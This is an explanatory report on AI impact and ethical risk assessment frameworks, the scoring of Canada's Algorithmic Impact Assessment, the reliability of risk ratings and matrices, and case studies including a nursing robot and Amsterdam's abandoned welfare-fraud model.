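ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is international guidance on impact assessments for AI systems. An organisation decides when it needs an assessment, who will carry it out and who must approve it. The assessors then describe the system, its data, the setting in which people will use it and the people it may affect. They also consider foreseeable failures and misuse. They record benefits as well as harms, so an assessment of RoboTed would include the benefit to a parent who wants to cook dinner while it minds the child. Because ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance and sets no requirements, an organisation cannot be certified against it. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does set requirements for managing AI, including a requirement to assess the impact of AI systems. A certifier can therefore ask to see a company's impact assessments, though the certificate covers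 the company's management system and not its toys.

ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, is a self-assessment checklist. An expert group set up by the European Commission published it in 2020 to turn the group's earlier ethics guidelines into practical questions. Its seven sections cover human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Some of the questions fit a talking toy closely, such as whether people might become attached to the system and, if so, whether the developers have taken measures to deal with the consequences. A company can answer yes to the second question because of a single line in the manual. The online version turns the answers into a chart of how well the company thinks it is doing, which the company does not have to show to anyone.

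The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is for whole organisations. It groups its 72 outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Several outcomes concern follow-up. For example, an organisation should track known risks over time, document the residual risks to buyers and users, and plan how it will monitor a system after release. Most checklists include less follow-up than this. But NIST lets each organisation decide which outcomes apply to it and how to achieve them, and collects no reports on whether the organisation achieved them.

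Microsoft wrote its impact assessment template for its own product teams and published it in 2022. A team lists the intended uses of its system and, for each use, the people affected and the possible benefits and harms. It also considers what would happen if the system failed or someone misused it. The team then lists the harms again with "preliminary" mitigations, most of which are still plans because teams fill in the form early. The form ends with a sign-off. Microsoft's internal rules require teams to update the form at least once a year and require further internal review for some sensitive uses. Other companies can use the template without adopting these rules. Outsiders can read the blank template but usually not the completed ones.

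Smaller teams may prefer a workshop. The Ethics Canvas, developed at the ADAPT research centre in Ireland, is a large sheet with nine boxes, modelled on one that start-ups use to plan their business. The group writes down which individuals and groups the product might affect, and how it might change their behaviour, relationships and view of the world. Other boxes cover conflicts between groups, product failures and the use of resources, and the last is for what the team can do about these problems. A group discussing a talking toy would probably realise within half an hour, without having read any standard, that a child might confide in it instead of her parents. But the resulting notes have no risk levels, no deadlines and no names beside the actions, and the findings may be lost if the person who took the notes leaves the company.

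### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is mandatory for federal departments that automate administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a visa or a benefit. Private companies, such as toy makers, don't have to use it. It is one of the few instruments with a published formula, a legal or policy duty to use it, and a duty to publish the result.

The current version of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and each answer earns points (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated May 2026).

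| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The department adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score, and the mitigation points to get the mitigation score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise the raw score is unchanged. The result, called the "current score", determines the impact level: Level I up to 25% of the maximum, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.

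A single mitigation point can change a system's impact level. Suppose a department scores 93 of the 169 risk points (55%), which puts its system at Level III, "high impact". Its mitigation answers earn 62 of 77 points (80.5%), just over the threshold for deducting 15% from the risk score. The deduction leaves about 79 points, or 47% of 169, and the system drops to Level II, "moderate impact". With 61 mitigation points (79.2%), the department would have received no deduction and the system would have stayed at Level III.

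The instruction could also mean subtracting 15 percentage points from the score. The example would then end at 40%, still Level II. But a raw score of 60% would fall to 51% (Level III) if 15% of its value were deducted, and to 45% (Level II) if 15 points were. The wording, "15% is deducted from the raw impact score", better fits deducting 15% of the score's value. On that reading, the deduction changes the level only for raw scores of roughly 26–29%, 51–58% and 76–88%, and never by more than one level.

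Under the government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a higher level brings stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement in decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise claims show Level I, with no peer review and no notice to the people affected. At Level II, according to an assessment by the immigration department, IRCC (2023), the department must consult at least one qualified expert or similar reviewer and publish the review or a plain-language summary. A department can therefore reduce the scrutiny of its mitigations by declaring enough of them.

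The points also don't depend on which risk a mitigation addresses. A department that had consulted nobody could still collect 67 of the 77 points, or 87%, and qualify for the deduction. The weighting of the risk questions is also odd, because data can contribute more points than the effects on people's rights, health and finances. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision and zero for everything else would score 60 of 169, or 36%, and count as moderate. No real system would have that profile, but it shows how far low-risk data can offset a grave effect on someone's life.

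### Who checks the answers?

The department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire. The Secretariat advises it to use a multidisciplinary team and to have documentary evidence ready in case someone asks for it. If the department doesn't know an answer, it should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about. But on risk questions it can understate the risk, so a department that knows little about its system can end up with a lower risk score than one that has investigated thoroughly.

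The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is an online form that shows the scores as a department fills it in, and departments may use it as often as they need. This helps with planning, but it also lets a team two points short of the threshold see the exact gap and go back over its answers.

The department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, to check that its answers match what it built. Few other instruments include this second assessment, but the department carries it out itself. Legal and privacy staff must take part, and the Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance with the directive. The Secretariat's guidance doesn't describe any routine inspection to compare the answers with the working system.

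Departments must publish the final results on the government's open data portal in English and French, and update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Anyone can then read which safeguards a department says it has. The IRCC assessment had a raw score of 52, a mitigation score of 35 and a current score of 52, so the declared mitigations evidently fell short of the threshold for lowering the score. The claims system had a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30. The mitigation answers didn't lower the score in either case, which is mildly reassuring, but two assessments can't show how often they do in others.

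Publication is a limited check. IRCC notes that it may withhold the system's rules to protect the integrity of the immigration system, and without the rules an outsider can't test most of the answers. Missing assessments are even harder to notice, because the portal holds only those that departments have published. Calculating the compliance rate would also require a complete list of the systems that ought to have an assessment.

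Scores from different years aren't comparable either, because the questions change. In an earlier version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat used 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the wording changed again in spring 2025. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reports that the officials in charge call the tool a work in progress. Revising it is sensible, but a system's score may drop from one version to the next even if the system hasn't changed.

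### What reviews of toolkits have found

Nobody knows exactly how many toolkits exist, partly because reviewers count them differently. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) draws on 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other organisations. It counts 13 tools and solutions found on Microsoft's website as one item. It describes much of the practical guidance as "ad-hoc" prompts that leave practitioners to come up with their own solutions.

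The most detailed recent count is by Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*. They started with 1,313 papers and ended with 226 tools that gave concrete guidance. They excluded non-English tools and those they thought too general or too narrow, so the true number is certainly higher.

Only 82 of the 226 tools (36%) came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether the tools were usable or effective. Even a hypothetical case study counted, so RoboTed, a robot teddy bear that no company has ever built, would count as validation for ethical risk assessment. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that untested tools can give a false sense of assurance. They suggest that one reason for the lack of testing is that experts who have consulted widely while building a tool may feel it doesn't need any.

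Among the 82 validated tools, 78% were for developers and 54% for designers. Only 18% were for an organisation's leaders, who decide whether to delay a launch or pay for a redesign. 11% were for people who use a system in their work, and 10% were for communities it affects. Most tools for affected communities are for monitoring, when the product is already out and may have done harm. Only one validated tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, gives these communities a part in deciding whether a system is worth building.

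The tools also concentrate on the middle of a product's life. About 60% of the validated ones cover building the statistical model, while 27% cover monitoring, 23% cover deployment and 17% cover the early decision about what the product is for. Few tools therefore address early decisions such as whether RoboTed should look after children at all.

Even the 27% figure overstates how many tools deal with follow-up, because Kuehnert and colleagues define monitoring as recording how a model behaves over time and responding to it. The maker of a bear like RoboTed could monitor its speech recognition for years without anyone asking whether the company had built in the secure data logger that the assessors proposed. Their scheme divides a product's life into nine stages, none of which is for checking what was done about each finding.

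Only two validated tools cover all nine stages. One is Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, which is separate from the company's impact assessment template and focuses on fairness. The other is the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework, a set of questions for auditors to ask an organisation. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025), which criticises the "toolkitification" of AI ethics, recommends that future toolkits treat ethics as a collective process that includes business decisions as well as design. Designers who use a good checklist to identify a harmful feature usually need someone else's permission to remove it.

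## How far can the judgements be trusted?

Two competent teams could assess the same toy with the same toolkit and produce quite different tables. They might find different hazards, rate the same hazard differently, or combine their ratings in a way that ranks the risks wrongly. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, and have rarely measured how well whole teams agree. Each of the published assessments of RoboTed, Purrble and Ari was done by just one team, so we don't know what a second team would have written.

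### Finding different hazards

Ready-made lists of hazards differ widely in what they leave out. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares three collections: risks that developers describe in model cards, the short documents that accompany AI models on the Hugging Face website; a repository of risks from academic and industry frameworks; and a database of real incidents compiled from news reports. Malicious use, such as fraud, made up 4% of the developers' risks, 17% of those in the repository and 22% of the incidents. Over-reliance and loss of human agency made up 0.6%, 7% and 2% respectively.

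A team guided by the developers would spend little time on fraud or over-reliance, while one guided by the incidents would examine fraud closely but might still neglect over-reliance, because a child who slowly comes to prefer a toy to her friends is unlikely to make the news. A team can also think carefully about one hazard and miss a closely related one. RoboTed's table covers what the chatbot might say about feelings, but has no row for a chatbot that tells a child something dangerous or unsuitable.

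People who work from the same list also pick different harms. In *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025), 251 students attended an hour's lecture on AI bias, read short descriptions of biased systems, and chose from a list the harms that might follow. About 16 students answered each scenario. In the medical scenarios, between 42% and 80% of respondents chose the most popular harm for each affected group, even though they could choose more than one.

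If 42% of people would choose a particular harm, three people working separately would all miss it about 20% of the time. For a harm that only 16% would choose, such as extra work for patients in one scenario, all three would miss it 59% of the time. Discussion might help a real team do better, but the team may also have to think of the harms without a list.

### Rating the same hazard

Over-trust and emotional dependence have no agreed measure, so assessors must rely on judgement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely expert judgements match. Three psychiatrists each rated the same 360 replies from language models to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm. They had a detailed written scale and spent 90 minutes beforehand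 practising and discussing their differences.

Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. A value of 1 would be perfect, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The correlation was 0.19 for severity and 0.16 for likelihood, and no factor reached 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about suicide than on those about ADHD.

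The disagreement may have been smaller than these figures suggest. The ratings deviated by only about half a point on average, and the intraclass correlation is low whenever the items are much alike, because there is little variation to detect. But that can't explain the disagreement over "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply acknowledges the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and a colleague gave 163 of them a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

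More practice with the scale probably wouldn't bring the two experts' ratings closer, because they disagree about what an AI ought to do. Assessors of a talking toy could easily disagree in the same way. One might be content if the toy never claims to have feelings, while another might want it to tell the child regularly that it is a machine. Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging such ratings produces a score that reflects neither expert's view.

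The psychiatrists' ratings of severity and likelihood were also strongly correlated (0.91). The psychiatrists seem to have formed one overall impression of danger and based both ratings on it. Multiplying the two ratings to assess risk would then largely count the same impression twice.

Assessors agree much more when they answer narrower questions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses the security of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people rated threats from a fixed list on 21 separate factors, and the researchers calculated a severity band from their answers. The bands matched those of the original rater in 111 of 120 cases. The raters did not have to find the threats or decide which factors mattered, which are the hardest parts of an ethical risk assessment. Still, the result is a good reason to break up vague questions, since two assessors are more likely to agree on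 how many hours a day a child spends alone with a toy than on how dependent she is on it.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) used three of them to judge 1,200 medical replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was between 0.53 and 0.71 on problems with clear verbal signs, such as how a reply expresses a dose, but only 0.31 on overconfidence and 0.19 on the handling of high-risk medicines.

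### What a risk matrix does to the ratings

Many assessors use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, in which each cell gives a level of risk. One way to fill in the cells is to rank likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiply the ranks. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order even when every rating is correct.

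This example uses four risks from a talking toy, with invented numbers. Likelihood is the number of children affected out of 100, and severity runs from 0 to 100. On both scales, under 10 is low (1), 10 to 50 is medium (2), and above 50 is high (3). The expected harm is the likelihood multiplied by the severity.

| Risk | Children affected per 100 | Severity | Matrix score | Expected harm per 100 children |
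|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toy breaks and the child is upset | 12 | 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 144 |
| The child tells only the toy about a serious problem | 9 | 95 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 855 |
| A stranger listens through the toy | 1 | 60 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 60 |
| The child neglects her friends for the toy | 45 | 45 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2,025 |

The broken toy scores higher than the serious problem that no adult hears about, although the toy's expected harm is about a sixth as large. It gets the same score as the neglect of friends, which causes 14 times as much harm.

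Changing the scores doesn't solve the problem. If the assessors ranked low likelihood with high severity above medium likelihood with medium severity, the unheard problem would correctly rank above the broken toy. But the listening stranger would also rank above the neglected friends, whose expected harm is more than 30 times as large. If the assessors gave both cells the same score, they couldn't rank any of the four risks. Cox concluded that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

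The fault is worst when common harms are mild and grave harms are rare. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that a random ranking can then be better than the matrix. Suppose a grid has only two levels on each side, both scales run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the likelihood and severity of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 has one high rating, so it counts as medium, but its expected harm is only 0.035. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has no high rating, so it counts as low, but its expected harm is 0.14. Under these assumptions every medium risk has a lower expected harm than every low one, so the designers would do better to rank the risks at random.

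Real products don't fit this pattern so neatly, but ethical hazards may tend towards it, since a toy that often annoys children will rarely do them lasting damage. Assessors can limit the problem by keeping both the likelihood and severity ratings visible and recording how unsure they are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts spread probabilities across levels of severity for each risk instead of choosing a single level. This takes more work, and the numbers are still judgements.

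### Do prompts and language models help?

Prompts can make people think of a wider range of harms. For *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of AI health products. Some started straight away, some first read AI-generated stories about the products, and some discussed the stories with simulated experts.

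Among those who started straight away, without stories, three kinds of harm (to health, to privacy and from loss of services) made up 79% of the answers. The answers were as varied as an even spread over about 5 of the 17 types of harm without stories, 8 with stories and 13 with discussion (entropies of 2.33, 2.93 and 3.70). Only people who had discussed the stories mentioned cultural and political harms.

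A wider list isn't necessarily more accurate, since the stories may just have suggested ideas to people. The two researchers who sorted the answers into types also agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Several tools use language models to suggest hazards. *RiskLens* (2026) describes one, Farsight, which finds reports of past incidents related to the product a designer is working on. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia ran the most relevant test of such help, reported in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026). They held ten workshops with 54 people and gave half the teams an AI assistant. Six teams assessed a chatbot companion, and four assessed a system for allocating kidneys to patients.

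For the chatbot, the teams with AI listed 96 risks and the teams without it listed 80. Outside raters found the AI-assisted teams' risks somewhat more plausible and severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, the teams with AI listed 46 risks and the others 42. The quality differed little, though the risks from teams with AI were more specific to the product. Each comparison had only two or three teams on each side, so one talkative team could account for much of the difference. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which is well behind newer models, so a current one might do better.

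Govers and colleagues also noticed that people thought of more long-term and systemic risks, while the AI's suggestions were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. One participant said the team became less critical of the tool when time was short. People who had used AI to assess the chatbot felt less anxious afterwards and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to friends or family. This might reflect better understanding of the product, but it's a worrying side effect for a tool meant to find faults.

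None of these experiments compared teams with and without the people a product affects. The kidney teams came from universities and companies, and the students in *ECHO* had to imagine how a patient might suffer. For now, the case for including affected people rests mainly on examples such as the Purrble trial, in which a transgender participant reported a problem that the toy's assessors had not listed.

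A company could also ask language models to rate the risks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models playing experts gave probabilities within 6% of human experts' estimates on average. The models' estimates also varied less than the humans', which could mean either real agreement or a lack of diversity, so a company that asks one model to play ten experts may get much the same opinion ten times. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with 50 people on simulated security risks. The models followed the general trend but missed subtler risks, and the most experienced people tended to give higher ratings.

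If a model assesses a product from the company's own documents, developers could also write those documents to win a favourable assessment, as *AIReg-Bench* (2025) warns. An outside reviewer who used the same model as the company would probably repeat its mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the assessment was correct.

### Useful without being precise

Ethical risk assessment is subjective, but Winfield and colleagues defend it because it suggests new functions, prompts design changes and shows when a feature is too risky to keep. For example, Purrble's maker can see the reason for washable fur whether the hygiene risk is rated low or medium.

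This is a good reply where the changes are easy to make. A mistaken finding then wastes only a little design time, and if two teams produce different lists, the designers can use both. The reply also supports using an assessment to decide what to test with children.

The reply is weaker when a wrong judgement in either direction could have serious consequences, as in deciding whether to remove RoboTed's child-minding function. It does not justify treating the levels as measurements, for example by comparing two toys on their number of high risks or setting a pass mark. It also does not justify leaving a risk alone because someone rated it low, though this is probably one of the main things people use the levels for.

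Govers and colleagues argue that teams come to understand a product's consequences by generating ideas themselves, which counts against letting a language model write the whole assessment. If the main benefit of an assessment is that designers think harder about the product, they lose most of it when they only approve a finished document. Some participants preferred to list their own ideas first and consult the AI afterwards, which seems a sensible compromise.

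### Removing a finding by re-rating it

Unreliable ratings make it hard to check whether a company acted on its findings. Pickering's *Risk Matrices* notes that people also use matrices to re-rate a risk after introducing a control, to show that the control works. Suppose a toy maker gives a high rating to the risk that a child believes the toy loves her. It then adds a line to the manual and re-rates the risk as medium. If company policy requires action only on high risks, the company no longer has to act on the finding, even though the toy behaves as before.

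This can happen without anyone lying. In the psychiatrists' study, replacing the lenient rater with the strict one would have changed 163 ratings from 4 to 2, even though the replies being rated were the same. A company could produce a similar shift on purpose by choosing its own assessors or repeating the assessment until it likes the answer. An outsider who sees only the final table can't tell a deliberate shift from an honest change of mind.

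A lower rating would be more convincing if the same people had rated both versions of the toy without knowing which was which. At the very least, the company should keep the old rating beside the new one and record why the rating changed and what it changed in the product, because a new rating alone doesn't reduce the risk.

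## What have assessments changed in real projects?

Few projects have published enough to show what happened after an assessment. Three have published at least some of this information: a disinfection robot in a European hospital, a German robot that helps nurses move bedridden patients, and a model that Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. Both robot teams used BS 8611. Amsterdam used other kinds of impact assessment, tried its model on real applicants, and then abandoned it.

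### A hospital disinfection robot

In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023) describe the arrival of a robot in a hospital radiology department. They assessed it first with the Ethics Canvas, the large sheet of boxes for group discussion, and then with BS 8611.

The canvas listed 49 ways the robot was likely to affect the people with a stake in it, and 11 ways failure or misuse could affect the department's service. The team drew eight measures from these 60 entries. The BS 8611 assessment then identified nine risks that the team thought highly likely, and led the team to propose eight more measures.

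The nine risks came from a separate exercise with a different tool, not from narrowing down the 49 effects. An effect can be welcome as well as harmful. For example, a robot that saves a radiographer from wiping down a scanner helps her, though it may also leave a cleaner with fewer hours. The totals therefore don't show how many of the 49 effects were harmful or what became of them.

McGinn and colleagues found the tools complementary because the canvas encouraged subjective, bottom-up thinking, while BS 8611 gave a broader, top-down view. The eight extra measures are some evidence for this, but a team might also have found more just by assessing the same robot a second time. To separate the two explanations, another team would have had to use the canvas twice.

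The abstract doesn't link any of the 16 measures to a change in the robot. According to the abstract, the team "identified" the first eight and "proposed" the rest, and a proposed measure could concern the robot, the cleaning rota or a sign on the door. The case therefore shows that the method can produce a manageable list of measures for a working hospital, which RoboTed could not show, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone carried them out.

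At least two of the assessors had ties to Akara, a company that makes disinfection robots and probably made the one in the 2023 study. TechCentral.ie's *Dublin robotics company aids decontamination efforts at UK hospitals* identifies McGinn as Akara's chief executive. McGinn and Niamh Donnelly, another assessor, gave the company as an affiliation on *Exploring the Applicability of Robot-Assisted UV Disinfection in Radiology* (McGinn, Scott and colleagues, 2021). If the robot was Akara's, this was at least partly a first-party assessment, which has the advantage that a chief executive who helps write the findings can order the changes.

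Akara has since supplied two ultraviolet decontamination robots to the Friarage Hospital in England, though they may be a different model, according to Silicon Republic's *Akara Robotics cleans up with robots in UK hospitals* (2024). A hospital in that position could still ask the supplier for the 16 measures and check each one on the robot itself.

### PfleKoRo, a robot for nurses

The German research ministry funded PfleKoRo, which ran from February 2020 to July 2023. The team adapted a lightweight KUKA robot arm to turn a bedridden patient onto their side, or to hold up a leg while a nurse dresses a wound.

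Nurses helped to choose these tasks. Nielsen (2025), in *Nutzer\*innenorientierung in der Entwicklung eines Roboters für die Pflege*, a dissertation on how the project involved users, reports that nurses in focus groups rejected robot feeding of patients for ethical reasons. The arm was too weak to move a patient up the bed or out of it. In a questionnaire, nurses most wanted help with turning patients, and said that holding a leg took the longest. Feeding might have ranked below these tasks even without the ethical objection. The rejection of robot feeding may be the project's most important ethical judgement, but it came from the study of what nurses needed, not from the BS 8611 assessment.

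The team began the assessment with a list of risks from the literature, which its members and a legal expert checked. Sixteen nurses then discussed the robot in three online focus groups of two hours each. A doctor on the team interviewed four intensive-care patients and four relatives. These interviews lasted 13 to 26 minutes and included only one open question about negative consequences. Nobody had used the robot, so the nurses worked from a written scenario and the patients and relatives from a short video.

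*Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* reports what nurses feared. One nurse thought a patient might feel like an item on a production line, because people know robot arms from car factories. Another expected pressure from the employer to use an expensive machine whether or not it helped. Nurses also pointed out that a colleague who helps turn a patient may notice a wound and mention it, which the robot can't do.

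At the end, each nurse named up to three issues as most urgent. Safety got ten mentions, the effort of using the robot eight, its frightening appearance five, and staffing only one. But six of the eight patients and relatives had worried that a hospital might count the robot as a member of staff and employ fewer nurses. If the team had asked only nurses, it would have put staffing near the bottom of the list.

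Some risks came from neither group. One, from the literature, was that the robot might misjudge the position of a dark-skinned patient's leg because its developers had trained or adjusted it on too narrow a range of people. Members of the team added the environmental risks, such as having to scrap the whole robot because one part had failed. The case supports the advice to involve users, but also shows that a team can't rely on them to find every risk.

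### From risk list to prototype

In the PfleKoRo project, a healthcare researcher and an engineer copied the ethical risks into the project's central risk analysis, which followed the medical-device standard ISO 14971. The team also copied the measures into the engineers' central list of requirements. The published tables for RoboTed and Purrble don't show these steps. In PfleKoRo, the worry about skin colour became a requirement that the robot work equally well with different skin colours, accents, and male and female voices, in the same list as the requirements for the motors.

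The team also planned how to check each requirement. It chose hardware or software tests for functions, legal review for data protection and liability, social assessment for matters such as the reputation of nursing, and user studies for questions such as how patients experience the robot. Nielsen's summary of the results repeats the requirement about skin colour and voices but gives no test result for it.

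The follow-up does show that the worry about appearance was still unresolved when the project ended. Nurses had suggested giving the robot a name and making it look less industrial. This partly conflicted with the team's own requirements, which limited human-like design so that patients would not be deceived about what the machine was. A designer could satisfy both with soft colours and rounded covers. But people who saw the prototype still criticised its size, slowness and very technical look, and nurses still feared that it would put patients off, a risk the assessment had found two years earlier.

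In the final survey, 77% of the answers to questions about ethical concerns rejected the concern, and 82% of participants said they would use the robot or agree to its use. The figures are encouraging for a prototype, but they don't measure what the mitigations achieved. The participants had watched a video or a live demonstration and had not worked with the robot on a ward. The team also had no earlier survey with the same questions, and several patients had never been worried. Among the nurses, 23% still expected no reduction in their workload and another 15% were undecided.

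Staffing was the concern that drew the most agreement. No change to the arm could address it, because hospital managers decide how many nurses to employ. Only a hospital can meet a requirement such as "must not replace staff", even if an engineer writes it.

The PfleKoRo team liked the structure of BS 8611, but found that it gave more help with what to look for than with how to find it. They had to work out for themselves how to involve users, and took most of their focus-group questions from two existing schemes for assessing health technology. They also warned that a method focused on what to avoid is less useful for imagining what a good robot would do. Participants mentioned some benefits without being asked. A patient observed that the robot "is never in a bad mood", and a nurse looked forward to not having to wait for a colleague.

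### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped that using a model called Smart Check to select applications would let it investigate fewer people and find more errors.

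Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 items, including assets and previous benefits, and flagged those above a threshold. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. People still investigated the flagged applications and made the final decisions.

Few projects are likely to have been assessed more. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, an official Dutch list of government algorithms, mentions a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment, among others. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

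The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it objected to particular variables such as year of birth. The city made the technical change of dropping age and some other variables, but rejected the council's main advice and continued.

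### The bias figures

The city then tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. To decide whether it was fair, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Other measures of bias can give the opposite answer. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of a journalistic investigation, shows that the first model flagged about 530 of every 1,000 applicants without Dutch nationality. Of these, 177 were wrongly flagged, meaning they had done nothing that needed investigating. The model flagged about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. The city's measure compared the 177 with the 137, and by that measure the model was biased against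 foreigners. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on foreigners, so the model was biased against the Dutch if bias is measured by the accuracy of each flag.

To reduce the bias against foreigners, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had needed investigating, and more to cases in which they had not. They did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. This almost removed the gap they were targeting between the two groups, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

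| Stage | Sex | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Women more likely to be wrongly flagged | Dutch people more likely |
| First model, test without consequences | Men 14% more likely | Non-Dutch people 30% more likely, and non-Western almost twice as likely as Western |
| Reweighted model, same test | Men still more likely | Almost equal |
| Reweighted model, live pilot in 2023 | Women 22% more likely | Dutch people more likely |

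The bias in the pilot had changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain why. More than half of the past cases used in training had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so it is not surprising that the model flagged too many. But that doesn't explain why the extra mistakes fell on women and Dutch people.

Some of the change may be chance. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Suppose, with invented group sizes, that the model wrongly flagged 96 of 800 men and 117 of 800 women, or 22% more women than men. Even if the model treated the sexes equally in the long run, a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in eight. According to the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation could not determine whether the model discriminated.

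According to the same page, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The journalists concluded that it led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed one. The disagreement is hard to settle because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

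### Stopping the pilot

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a finding changing what happened to a product. But the written assessments had all allowed the project to continue. The pilot's results seem to have mattered most, and they came at a politically sensitive time, a few years after a national scandal in which an algorithm had helped to accuse thousands of innocent parents of fraud. Earlier that month, Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, had also recommended stopping the project. He argued that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk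 of automating unequal treatment. The Participation Council had made much the same argument 20 months before.

Stopping the model removed its risks but left the old process in place, with its own biases. In 2024 a draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. This design is sensible because investigators who check only people they suspect never learn how many errors they would have found among the rest. By June 2025, however, the city had postponed a promised report on human bias several times.

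### What the journalists could check

Amsterdam gave the journalists its documents, its code and several versions of the model. European data protection law prevented it from sharing the applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them on the real data. The city then sent back totals for eight ways of dividing the applicants, such as by sex, age and citizenship. The totals covered the model before and after reweighting, as well as the training data, the first test and the pilot.

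With these, the journalists could follow one finding from the first model to the pilot. They confirmed the bias in the first model, saw that reweighting had reduced it, and saw the opposite bias appear in the pilot. They also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents than applicants without children, and that reweighting by nationality had widened that gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

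The check had limits. The journalists had to trust the city's totals, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them, and the totals largely agreed with internal reports. A more serious problem was that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original division of the data into training and test sets, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same, but others who plan to keep records now and check them later may have the same problem.

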